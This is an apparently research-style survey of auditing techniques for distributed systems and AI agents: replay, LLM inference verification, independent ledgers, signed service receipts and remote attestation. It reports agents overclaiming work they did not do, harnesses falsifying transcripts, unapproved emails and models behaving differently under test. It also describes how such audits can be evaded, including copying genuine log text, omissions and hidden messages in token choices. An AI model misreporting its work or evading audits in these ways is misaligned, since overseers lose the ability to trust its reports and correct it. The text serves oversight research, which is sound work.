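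Tang and colleagues prove that whenever correct machines disagree about a final entry, the signatures identify at least one culprit. They can't guarantee finding more than one, because a single culprit is enough to break Raft. The auditor compares signatures without replaying anything, so the audit takes little computation. With short messages, the method reached 87.8% of ordinary Raft's maximum speed and increased delay by 44 milliseconds (46%).

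*IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2021) does the same for a shared ledger that several companies run with a variant of PBFT. Suppose Alice has a receipt for a deposit of $1 million into Bob's account. Bob later asks for his balance and gets a receipt that doesn't show the money. Bob takes both receipts to an enforcer, such as a court, which orders the companies to hand over the part of the ledger between the two transactions. An auditor replays this part and finds where it contradicts the receipts.

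Each receipt carries signatures from 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 replicas. If two receipts contradict each other, at least f + 1 replicas signed both, by the same arithmetic that makes PBFT's quorums overlap. These replicas, at least a third of the total, are faulty.

This works even if every replica is faulty. Together they could rewrite the whole ledger, but the receipts commit them to the old one. If they refuse to produce any ledger, the enforcer penalises them. The system handled more than 47,000 transactions per second, so the evidence adds little overhead. But the system can't assign blame if the replicas never issue a receipt, and it depends on an enforcer with power over the companies.

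### Faults that replay misses

PeerReview's guarantees cover only messages, and only the part of a component's behaviour that follows from its inputs. Replay can't show whether those inputs were true, so it can't catch the weather station that reports a breeze as a gale.

How much this matters depends on where the designer draws the boundary of a component. The inspection program can't forge readings that the camera and scale sign. But if the camera and scale are plain devices wired to the program's computer, the program writes their readings to the log and can invent readings for items 37 to 100. When the reference implementation replays the log, it processes the invented readings correctly and reports "all inspected", just as the program did.

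A faulty component may also have an accomplice. Suppose client C breaks the rules by requesting more storage before it has released what it already has, and server B grants the request. Client A sees only B's messages to A, which are all correct. In PeerReview, B's witnesses extract C's authenticators from B's log and pass them to C's witnesses, so B can protect C only by hiding part of its log, which risks exposing B too. But if two faulty components exchange messages that never affect a correct one, nobody else can detect it. Haeberlen and colleagues consider this acceptable because, from the outside, both are behaving correctly. This is less reassuring when the components are AI agents that might use such messages to coordinate later actions.

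A component can also follow the rules and still defeat their purpose. The storage protocol allows deadlocks, for example when one client holds all the space on one server while waiting for space on a second, and another client holds all the space on the second while waiting for space on the first. The two clients could do this deliberately to block everyone else, and a replay would find nothing wrong. The designer has to change the protocol so that a deadlock can arise only if someone breaks a rule.

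Similarly, if the reference implementation has the bug that caused a wrong report, it will produce the same wrong report. A witness with an independently written version may detect the difference. Haeberlen and colleagues mention this as an unexpected benefit of their system.

### Making a program repeatable

A replay is meaningful only if a correct program always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Ordinary programs often don't, but designers can usually fix this. If a program uses random numbers, the log includes the seed, the starting value from which the program computes them. If it depends on the time, the log records when each event happened, and the replay uses those times instead of the real clock. For their file server, Haeberlen and colleagues also had to change 467 lines in the operating system, partly because it chose at random where to store data on the disk.

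A language model's output is harder to repeat. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Recording the seed makes the random choice repeatable, but the scores can still vary slightly between runs because of rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how many other users' requests it is processing at once. A tiny difference in the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens can change one token, and the rest of the text then develops differently. *DiFR*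 (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it always picked the highest-scoring token.

### Re-running a language model

A verifier can avoid most of this problem by giving the model the prompt and the complete original output, and checking at each position whether the next token fits. A small difference at one token then doesn't affect the rest. This is also faster than having the model write a new text, because the model can process all positions at once.

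Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use this to check whether a company that rents out access to a model really ran the model it advertised. Every 32 tokens, the company records the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer, compressed into 258 bytes. Large numbers are the least sensitive to rounding. The verifier recomputes them and counts how many differ in order of magnitude:

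| What differed between the original run and the check | Mismatches out of 128 |
| --- | --- |
| Only the type or number of graphics processors | At most 20 |
| Only the software for one part of the computation (attention) | At most 28 |
| The prompt, with a hidden extra instruction | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

A threshold of 38 separated the honest runs from the dishonest ones without error. Lower numerical precision showed up in the finer digits, which have separate thresholds. However, Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same measurements, so the error rate on new data could be higher. They also expect small changes to a prompt or a model to be much harder to detect.

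Karvonen and colleagues point out a more basic weakness in the method. A company could write any text it liked, run the correct model over that text once and record the numbers. The check would pass even though the model never generated the text, because the check shows only that the correct model processed the text.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore check the choice of tokens too. The company and the verifier use the same seed, so the verifier can compute which token the sampling program should have picked. In honest runs, the company's token matched the verifier's more than 98% of the time. When the tokens differed, the verifier measured how far the company's token fell short of the expected one, and averaged this over many tokens.

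After about 300 tokens, and with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method almost perfectly identified companies that had saved money by storing each of the model's parameters in only 4 bits. Subtler ways of saving money took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the method couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when honest companies used different types of processors, but it could when the company and the verifier used the same type.

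If a company doesn't share its seeds, users can still test it with requests that turn randomness off. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in the same way. The remedy is to check ordinary requests.

The remaining 2% of tokens are a problem if a single word matters. In a report of 1,000 tokens, up to about 20 might differ for innocent reasons, mostly where two tokens had almost the same score. If "sound" and "cracked" had almost the same score for item 30, a company could choose the word it preferred, and the check would treat the difference as rounding. A company could also use such choices to hide a message in the text.

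### From similar to identical

More recent work removes this freedom by making the results identical down to the last bit. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the variation in ordinary serving software is not random. The same model gave exactly the same numbers every time if the processor type, software versions, number format, number of simultaneous requests and way of splitting the work between processors stayed the same. The only random differences came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and modern software rarely uses them.

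Most of these conditions are fixed when a company sets up its machines. Only the number of simultaneous requests changes constantly, and recording it takes one extra number per step. With this information, a check can only pass or fail. The verifier doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several types of Nvidia graphics processors, and tested it on all 36 layers of a small Qwen model.

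A company can instead use software in which other users' requests don't affect the order of additions. *CoRun* (2026) lists Thinking Machines, SGLang and vLLM among the developers of such software. Cankaya puts the loss of speed in an early version at about 20%, though DeepSeek reports very little loss for its own. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes writing the text at full speed, then checking it with a fixed order of additions and rewriting any part that differs.

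Identical results also make disputes simple to settle. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which others re-run a disputed request and test whether the outputs are equal. In *Verde* (Arun, 2025), a client gives the same job to several companies, and an arbitration protocol finds the correct result if at least one of them is honest. The client therefore needs only f + 1 companies, as in PeerReview, because a referee can check who is right instead of counting votes.

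All these methods require access to the model's parameters. Outsiders can use them on openly available models, but only the owner or someone the owner trusts can use them on a secret model. Cryptographic proofs could in principle hide the parameters, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such method would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer.

### What this proves about an agent's actions

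A successful check proves that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. Checking can reveal that a company used a cheaper model, or that someone later rewrote the output.

Replaying a log doesn't reveal a model that misreports what it did. Suppose an agent opens 150 of 240 proofs and then claims to have read them all, as many agents did in OverclaimBench. A verifier that re-runs the model on the same transcript will get the same false claim, so the check will pass. PeerReview finds components that deviate from a trusted reference implementation. Here the reference implementation is the model itself, which makes false claims as part of its normal behavior, so replay doesn't flag them as deviations.

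Replaying an agent's whole log has similar limits. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds everything an agent did from its log, using the recorded model and tool responses instead of calling the model or tools again. An example run with 671 log entries, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, came out identical each time. Replay can help show why an agent reached a conclusion, or what it would have done with a different setting. But if someone had put an invented tool response into the log before the replay, the system would have reproduced that too.

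Calling the tools again often doesn't help check a log, because a file may have changed since the agent read it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) observes that replaying a tool on changed data tests something different from replaying its recorded response. Calling the tools again would also repeat actions such as payments.

A better approach is to apply PeerReview to the harness instead of the model. The harness is ordinary code, so a witness can replay it exactly. The company that runs the model signs each output, and the owner of each tool signs each request it receives and each response it sends. The harness then can't invent a file's contents or omit a tool call that the model requested without failing an audit. Once a transcript passes the audit, a supervisor can use it to compare the agent's claim about 240 proofs with the files it opened. But someone other than the agent's operator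 must sign the tool responses, and there may be nobody else to do so when the tool is a command on the operator's own machine.

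## Comparing a log with an independent record

Hash chains and signatures protect a log's integrity but don't show whether the log is complete, meaning it has an entry for every event it should cover. If the robot arm drops item 12 and the inspection program never logs the drop, every hash will still match, because there was no entry to change.

To find a missing entry, somebody has to compare the log with an independent record, one written by a party the component doesn't control. PeerReview does this for messages, since every receiver keeps signed evidence of what it received. Financial auditors do it for whole companies. They look for sales missing from the books by starting from the delivery notes and checking that each one has an entry. They also work in the other direction, from the books to the delivery notes, to check that the recorded sales took place.

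### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this practice to a constructed example. A firm has an AI agent that summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this as it stands, because it doesn't say which emails count, over what period, or what approval means. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anybody looks at the evidence:

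- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The rewritten claim is that a signed-in person approved every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The approval must come before the email and name its recipient and attachment. The relevant records are the log the agent writes itself, an authorisation server's record of approvals, and a mail gateway's record of every email that leaves the firm.

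The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and contains three such emails. The gateway lists four from the agent's account, and the server has no approval for the fourth. The agent may have sent that email without approval, or a person may have used the same account, so Zhao leaves the verdict open until another record shows who sent it. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, that would settle the question.

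Another email in the example does refute the claim. The agent sent a document to a press address after a confirmation in its chat interface. The agent's log and the gateway both list the email, so the agent clearly sent it. The server's list of approvals is complete for the period and has none for this email. The confirmation doesn't count, because the agent's own interface recorded it and the policy requires an approval from the server.

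If the server had lost its records for that hour, the verdict would be uncertain again, because the missing approval could have been among the lost records.

### Why the agent's log can't confirm compliance

Zhao proves that the agent's log alone can never confirm the claim. A rule takes certain records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

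Suppose the agent sends two approved emails, *a* and *b*, and logs them. Now suppose it also sends an unapproved email *c* and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict. Since "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c* and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, a sound rule can only return "undecidable". The same kind of argument showed why three components can't tolerate a Byzantine fault without signatures.

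The agent could have hidden such an email in any month, so no sound rule that uses only its log can return "supported". Giving the log's hashes to outside witnesses doesn't help, because an email that never entered the log doesn't change the hashes.

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. If reliable records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete list of approvals includes no approval for it, the claim is false whatever the missing records contain.

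The proofs assume that the gateway and the server accurately record what passes through them, and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. The claim would be no easier to confirm if the agent could also invent actions. Even an accurate gateway log supports the claim only if every email has to pass through the gateway. If the agent can open a free webmail account, an email sent from it may be missing from both records.

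A supervisor who accepts some risk of error can check a sample, but must draw it from the independent record. Suppose the gateway lists 400 emails and the agent's log lacks four of them. Looking up 100 random gateway entries in the log has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the gaps. A sample drawn from the log can't find any, because it can't include the missing emails.

### Agents whose harness is the only writer

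In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for anything like the gateway's record. None keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a suitable append-only log, but the framework itself writes it. The other thirteen keep no such log.

A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard. No human checked this particular result, and it doesn't cover products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

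Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to one of the frameworks, aider, and made aider falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because it covers whatever aider writes.

They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accidentally leaves things out of its records. It accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains a setting it doesn't accept. With GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the records, across 19 of 28 runs.

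SWE-agent didn't carry out the calls it refused, so what is missing from the log is mostly the model's attempts rather than its actions. The gaps still matter to an investigator, because an attempt to delete a log could go missing in the same way. Of the study's 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### What readers notice

A careful reader might notice that something is wrong with a record. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses work on 14 programming tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. They then copied 115 of the records and altered each copy in one place by removing an entry, changing one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or adding one for something that never happened. They refined their method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, couldn't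 pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance.

Each reader then judged one record at a time, without the other copy:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many records. If one record in 100 were altered, only about 2% of the records Gemini flagged would be altered, compared with about 9% of those Claude flagged. The people were unpaid volunteers, and professional auditors might do better.

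Omissions are especially hard to notice. Dai and colleagues asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful. It called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones, so it hardly distinguished the two. It flagged all 14 records with an invented sentence, because the records contained no test output to support it. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

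The records still helped with debugging. The three models identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs with a record, compared with 17% or less with only the final code. But they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. Gemini reported that 96% of the passages it cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, but the true figure was 41%. The reported and true figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 87% and 69% for Claude. Asking a model how well the evidence supports its conclusion therefore doesn't replace checking the evidence.

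### A ledger outside the harness

Every harness has to exchange messages with the model, and it has to start processes and change files to get anything done. Dai and colleagues record both kinds of activity from outside the harness. One part of their recorder copies every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs each process and each changed file. These entries form a ledger that the harness can't write to.

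A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

1. It looks for each message, tool call and tool output from the ledger in the record. Anything missing is an omission.
2. It looks for each entry from the record in the ledger. Anything missing there is an invention or an altered entry. Dai and colleagues call this the reverse check.

In the aider runs with the invented sentence about passing tests, for example, the ledger ends with the model's last reply. The invented sentence has no counterpart there, so the reverse check reports it. The comparison found the falsehood in all 28 falsified runs.

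On the 115 altered records that the readers had judged, the comparison found 98 alterations. That isn't a fair contest, because the program could use the unaltered originals. An auditor has only one version of a record, so the later tests used one record at a time:

| Runs | Alterations found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
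| GPT-5.5 as the model, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 with the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false alarms in the DeepSeek runs arose because a harness sometimes adds text that never passes through the model, and the reverse check needs to exempt such text. Most of the 37 flagged records ended with a tool output that the harness never sent back to the model, because the run was over. Dai and colleagues had foreseen this for one harness and extended the exemption to two more after seeing the records. The exemption is reasonable, but the figure of 1 in 115 depends partly on that later change.

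The test with GPT-5.5 avoids this problem because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The comparison in the other direction did report omissions in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls from those records. The reverse check flagged all 199 clean records that they compared with the ledger of a different run, so loose rules don't explain why it had reported nothing before.

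Zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, and the 84 runs covered only 14 short tasks. For the last two harnesses, the comparison would have found 47 of the 56 alterations with the scoring script finalized beforehand, because that script couldn't read one harness's database properly.

An attacker who knows the rules can do better than random alterations. Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the relevant ledger entries, and had it add one false entry to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 reused genuine text from the same run, and all passed, because the check only tested whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger. For example, "All tests pass" could be copied from step 20, where it was true, to step 5, where it may be false. A stricter version, repaired after the first 50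 attempts, caught all of the next 50, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original check had flagged none.

### When the harness also deceives the model

A harness can get a false message into the ledger by sending that message to the model. Dai and colleagues tested this with a harness that replaced a failed test's output with a passing result before either the model or the record received it. The ledger keeps a copy of the messages sent to the model, so it contained the false result too.

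The test's exit code, recorded in the other part of the ledger, exposed the lie. Every process returns an exit code when it ends, and zero means it succeeded. The recorder had logged a failure code from the test itself, which contradicted the passing result. Comparing the two caught the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

In two of the runs, the software fault was still there at the end. Claude reported this correctly when it had only the harness's record, but reported the opposite when it also had the ledger. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest having a program compare the two records.

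### What the ledger misses

Exempting the final tool output from the reverse check prevents false alarms, but the check can then miss alterations to that output. One of the two alterations missed in the 84 runs changed "failed" to "passed" there. The exit code can reveal a false test result, but not a change to the contents of a file that the agent read last. The reverse check also skips the prompts that a harness writes, so an attacker could put a false entry there.

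A larger problem is that the operator, who runs the recorder, could rewrite both the ledger and the harness's record to match. A copy held by someone else would expose this, and the model provider may have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls. An operator that runs a model on its own machines has no outside copy, so its customers have to trust the ledger.

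The comparison also checks only the harness. It doesn't catch a false claim that the model really made, and neither does a replay. But the ledger gives a supervisor a trustworthy list of the files the agent opened, whereas OverclaimBench took its list from the transcript.

### Receipts signed by the service

An agent's owner may not control the machine the agent runs on, and may not trust the company that does. In that case, the services the agent calls can keep the independent record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which each service signs a receipt for what it received. Suppose an agent asks a mail service to send a contract:

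1. The agent presents an authorisation token, a signed permission to use the service. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the owner can read.
2. The service checks the signature on the token, so the agent can't substitute another key. It then sends the email or refuses.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
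4. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it, and adds it to a public Merkle tree log whose roots witnesses co-sign.
5. The owner searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. The receipt also shows which token the sender presented. In Zhao's example, this could settle whether the agent or a person sent the fourth email, if nobody else had the agent's token.

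The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the owner needs the original email to check what the agent sent. If the agent hands over a different version, the hash won't match. If it hands over nothing, the owner knows that the agent sent an email but not what was in it.

The biggest obstacle is that services have to choose to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says services currently have no reason to take part. Many actions also involve no service. An agent that deletes files on its operator's machine produces no receipts, and neither does an agent that does nothing, so the owner can't use receipts to tell them apart.

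A service can also collude with the operator and sign false receipts. If an action involves several services, a missing receipt from one of them may suggest collusion but doesn't prove it. A service may have its own reason to misreport, for example to blame the agent for a payment that the service itself made twice.

A log's search results can also be incomplete. If the log contains 20 receipts for a token and its operator returns only ten, all ten will pass every check. To guard against this, the owner can download the entire log, or services can submit each receipt to several independent logs. Figuera also suggests that a log could sign a statement that its search results are complete, but the current version of Sello doesn't include this.

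Receipts are therefore most useful for actions that must go through an outside company, such as payments. For work on the operator's own machines, a ledger like that of Dai and colleagues covers much more than receipts do. An owner could compare both with the agent's own report.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs but doesn't specify who must write them. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must also log the period of each use, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

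The duty doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws regulate. Whether an AI agent falls under these rules depends on what people use it for.

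Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. It covers logs "under their control", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. A provider could apparently meet Articles 12 and 19 with a log that its own harness writes and nobody else can check. Zhao similarly objects that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records, from which writers, would settle a particular claim.

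*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which these logs don't capture. The lack of an independent writer is a separate problem that needs its own fix.

Draft technical standards don't solve the problem either. Zhao discusses a draft internet standard for managing the identities of AI agents, which requires tamper-evident audit records. The required fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log that contains only "send email" can't show whether the agent emailed the right person, even if a party other than the agent wrote the log. Zhao recommends that standards require a named second writer for every type of consequential action, and a routine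 comparison of the two records.

### Storage and privacy

Storage and delay are weak reasons not to keep a second record. The ledger in *Hearsay* needs to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the harness's records, and that includes a full copy of them. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their entire file at every step and the recorder kept each version. Passing messages through the recorder added about a millisecond per model call.

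Sello receipts are also small, at 467 bytes each, and take about 0.45 milliseconds to create. An agent that makes 100,000 calls a day would produce about 47 megabytes of them. Figuera measured this on a laptop with a simulated log, so the creation time doesn't include network delay.

Privacy is a more serious concern. A ledger of everything that passes between a harness and a model duplicates everything the agent reads and writes, including customer data and any passwords it comes across, which gives an intruder a second place to steal them from. Zhao advises keeping only the fields the decision rule needs, and limiting who can see them and for how long. For the claim about approved emails, the gateway could store the recipient, the time, a hash of the attachment and the program that sent the email, but not the text.

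A narrower record can be used to check fewer things, though. If the firm later suspects that the agent revealed a client's name, the gateway's entries won't help. They also can't replace Dai and colleagues' ledger, which detects alterations by comparing the full text.

Storing hashes of the text would reduce exposure and still allow many of the same comparisons, but not all. One exemption, for example, compares the beginnings of two texts because a harness had shortened the output before sending it. Plain hashes also leak short or predictable data. Anyone who obtained the hash of a recipient's address could hash every address in the company directory until one matched. Mixing a secret key into each hash would prevent this, as long as the intruder can't get the key.

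Sello encrypts its receipts, but anyone can see a hash of the agent's token and which service signed each receipt. An observer could notice that the same agent contacts a particular clinic every week, without knowing what it asks. Issuing a new token for each task would prevent observers from linking the agent's receipts this way, but the owner would have to keep every token, because they can't look up a token's receipts without it.

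## Attestation: proving which code is running

Receipts from outside services don't cover an agent that works on its operator's own machine, where the operator could swap the harness for one that writes false logs. Remote attestation lets a customer check which software that machine has loaded. A chip in the machine signs a description of the software with a key that the operator shouldn't be able to extract.

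*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general design, which has three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide how far to trust the machine. In the warehouse, the contractor's computer is the attester and the supervisor is the relying party. She can hire a testing company as the verifier or check the evidence herself.

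### From power-on to signature

The contractor's computer starts a loader, which starts the operating system, which starts the inspection program. Its chip has a protected register that software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only hand the chip a hash, called a measurement, which the chip folds into the register:

new value = H(old value, measurement).

An attestation then works as follows:

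1. When the computer powers on, the register is set to R0 = 0, and a small program in read-only memory starts.
2. This program hashes the loader to get m1, and the chip computes R1 = H(R0, m1). Only then does the loader start.
3. The loader hashes the operating system, the chip computes R2 = H(R1, m2), and the operating system starts.
4. The operating system does the same with the inspection program, which gives R3 = H(R2, m3).
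5. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
6. The chip signs R3 together with the nonce. The computer returns the signature with a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the chip's key.
7. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It also computes R3 from approved copies of the three pieces of software and compares the two values.

The contractor might install a modified loader that starts a modified inspection program but gives the chip the hash of the approved one. This fails because the read-only program hashed the modified loader before it ran, so R1 already holds the wrong value. The loader can't reset R1 or feasibly find a measurement that would bring it back to the expected value.

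The nonce stops the contractor from replaying a signature made last week, before the software changed. But it shows only that the chip signed after the verifier sent the nonce. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the measurements themselves may date from when the machine started.

The contractor could also use one honest computer to answer the verifier and another to do the actual work. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, prevent this by having the measured software create a new key pair at startup and include the public key in the signed evidence. The supervisor then accepts only messages protected by that key pair, and the second computer doesn't have the private key.

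The verifier also needs to know which software the expected hash stands for. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. Without them, the verifier may learn only that the machine is still running the same unknown program. The chip's lowest-level software is usually secret, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

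Measuring software at startup doesn't stop the operator from reading or changing the computer's memory later. Many server processors therefore also offer a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which isolates a program and encrypts its memory. Intel's version for whole virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A successful attestation shows which code the machine loaded and what kind of chip it used. It doesn't show that the code is correct, because an exact copy of a buggy program has the expected hash. It also doesn't show that the program's inputs are true.

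Attestation also reveals little about what the program did later. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running program and changes it in memory, the register keeps its old value. If an enclave allows remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the signed hash has gone out, so Trask and colleagues disable such logins. They also speculate that if a model tampered with its harness or weights (the numbers that define the model), the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt at once. But that would require something to keep measuring the software while it runs.

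*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's behaviour instead of its code. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether the agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. This could catch an agent that opens files unrelated to that job, but a false sentence in the agent's final report may not break any of the constraints.

Attesting an agent's weights does little against misreporting, because it can't reveal a false claim that the approved weights produce. Re-running the model has the same limitation. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the general point that an enclave faithfully executes whatever code it is given but can't verify that an agent's intent was legitimate.

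Attesting the harness is more useful. It would have exposed the harness that Dai and colleagues modified to falsify its records, because the modified version has a different hash. If a customer has reviewed the harness's source code and the hash matches, a transcript showing that the agent opened only 150 of 240 proofs is good evidence against its claim to have read them all.

This works only if the agent can't change the harness while it runs. Many agents can execute commands, and if they do so inside the harness's enclave, they may be able to rewrite the log. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that an agent could bypass a safety filter this way. The commands can run on a separate machine instead, but then their outputs are inputs that the attestation doesn't cover.

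### Counters that never repeat

A harness and an operating system are a lot of code to trust. Preventing equivocation requires trusting much less code, and it is valuable because a group of components that sign their messages and can't equivocate needs only 2f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine faults.

*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposed giving each machine a small trusted log. The machine can add a value to the log or ask for a signed statement of the value at a given position, but it can't replace a value. If the log has discarded an old entry to save space, it signs a statement that the entry is forgotten. A faulty machine can still record a wrong answer, but it then has to give everybody the same one.

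*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduces the trusted part to little more than a counter and a key, in a device called a trinket. Each time a machine sends a message, its trinket raises the counter and signs the old value, the new value and a hash of the message. The counter never goes down, so no two messages can get the same number.

Suppose the inspection program tries to send "100 passed" to the supervisor and "97 passed" to the auditor. Both have received all its messages up to number 57.

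1. The program has its trinket sign "100 passed". The trinket moves from 57 to 58, and the program sends the signed message to the supervisor.
2. The program would like to give "97 passed" number 58 too, but the counter already stands at 58. The trinket moves from 58 to 59, and the program sends this message to the auditor.
3. The auditor sees that the message follows number 58, which she never received. She doesn't act on number 59 until she has number 58.
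4. If the program now sends her number 58, she learns that it told the supervisor "100 passed". If it doesn't, she accepts nothing more from it.

The supervisor and the auditor don't need to compare their copies of the log, which they would have to do if it could be forked. According to Levin and colleagues, a trinket therefore adds only a constant amount of communication per message, much less than PeerReview's witnesses need.

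The auditor must not skip a number. Veronese, Correia and colleagues explain in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that unique numbers alone don't prevent equivocation, because a faulty machine can send different messages to different receivers under different numbers. If all receivers process the machine's messages in numerical order, they all see the same sequence or stop at the first gap.

Their protocol, MinBFT (2013), uses such counters to tolerate one Byzantine fault with three replicas, where PBFT needs four:

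1. The client sends its request to all three replicas.
2. The primary's counter assigns the request a number, say 58, and the primary sends both to the others in a "prepare" message.
3. Each replica checks the number and sends the others a "commit" message, numbered by its own counter.
4. A replica that holds two valid commit messages (f + 1) carries out the request and replies to the client.
5. The client accepts a result once two replicas have sent the same one.

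MinBFT's primary can't give the same number to two different requests, so the replicas need one fewer round of messages than in PBFT. A faulty primary can still ignore a request, in which case the other replicas time out and choose a new primary.

Trusted logs can also make a group of four replicas safer. In one of Chun and colleagues' protocols, the group keeps working with one faulty replica. With two faulty, it may stop making progress, but the correct replicas never execute different sequences of requests. Chun and colleagues suggest this for banks, where no answer is better than a wrong one. A file server using their protocol for 2f + 1 replicas ran about 4% slower than one using PBFT, and 24% slower than an ordinary server. In that test, the replicas called the trusted log much as they would call the operating system, so a log on a separate chip would probably add more delay.

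### Attested evaluations of AI models

A company that publishes a good safety score might have tested a different model from the one it sells. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to check that the two models are the same. One enclave loads the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and signs the score together with hashes of all three. When a customer later sends a prompt, a second enclave checks that its model has the same hash, then signs the prompt, the response and the score together.

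Attestation prevents a company from testing one model and serving another. It doesn't detect a model that recognises the test and behaves differently, as Volkswagen's cars did, because the model's weights and their hash are the same in both situations.

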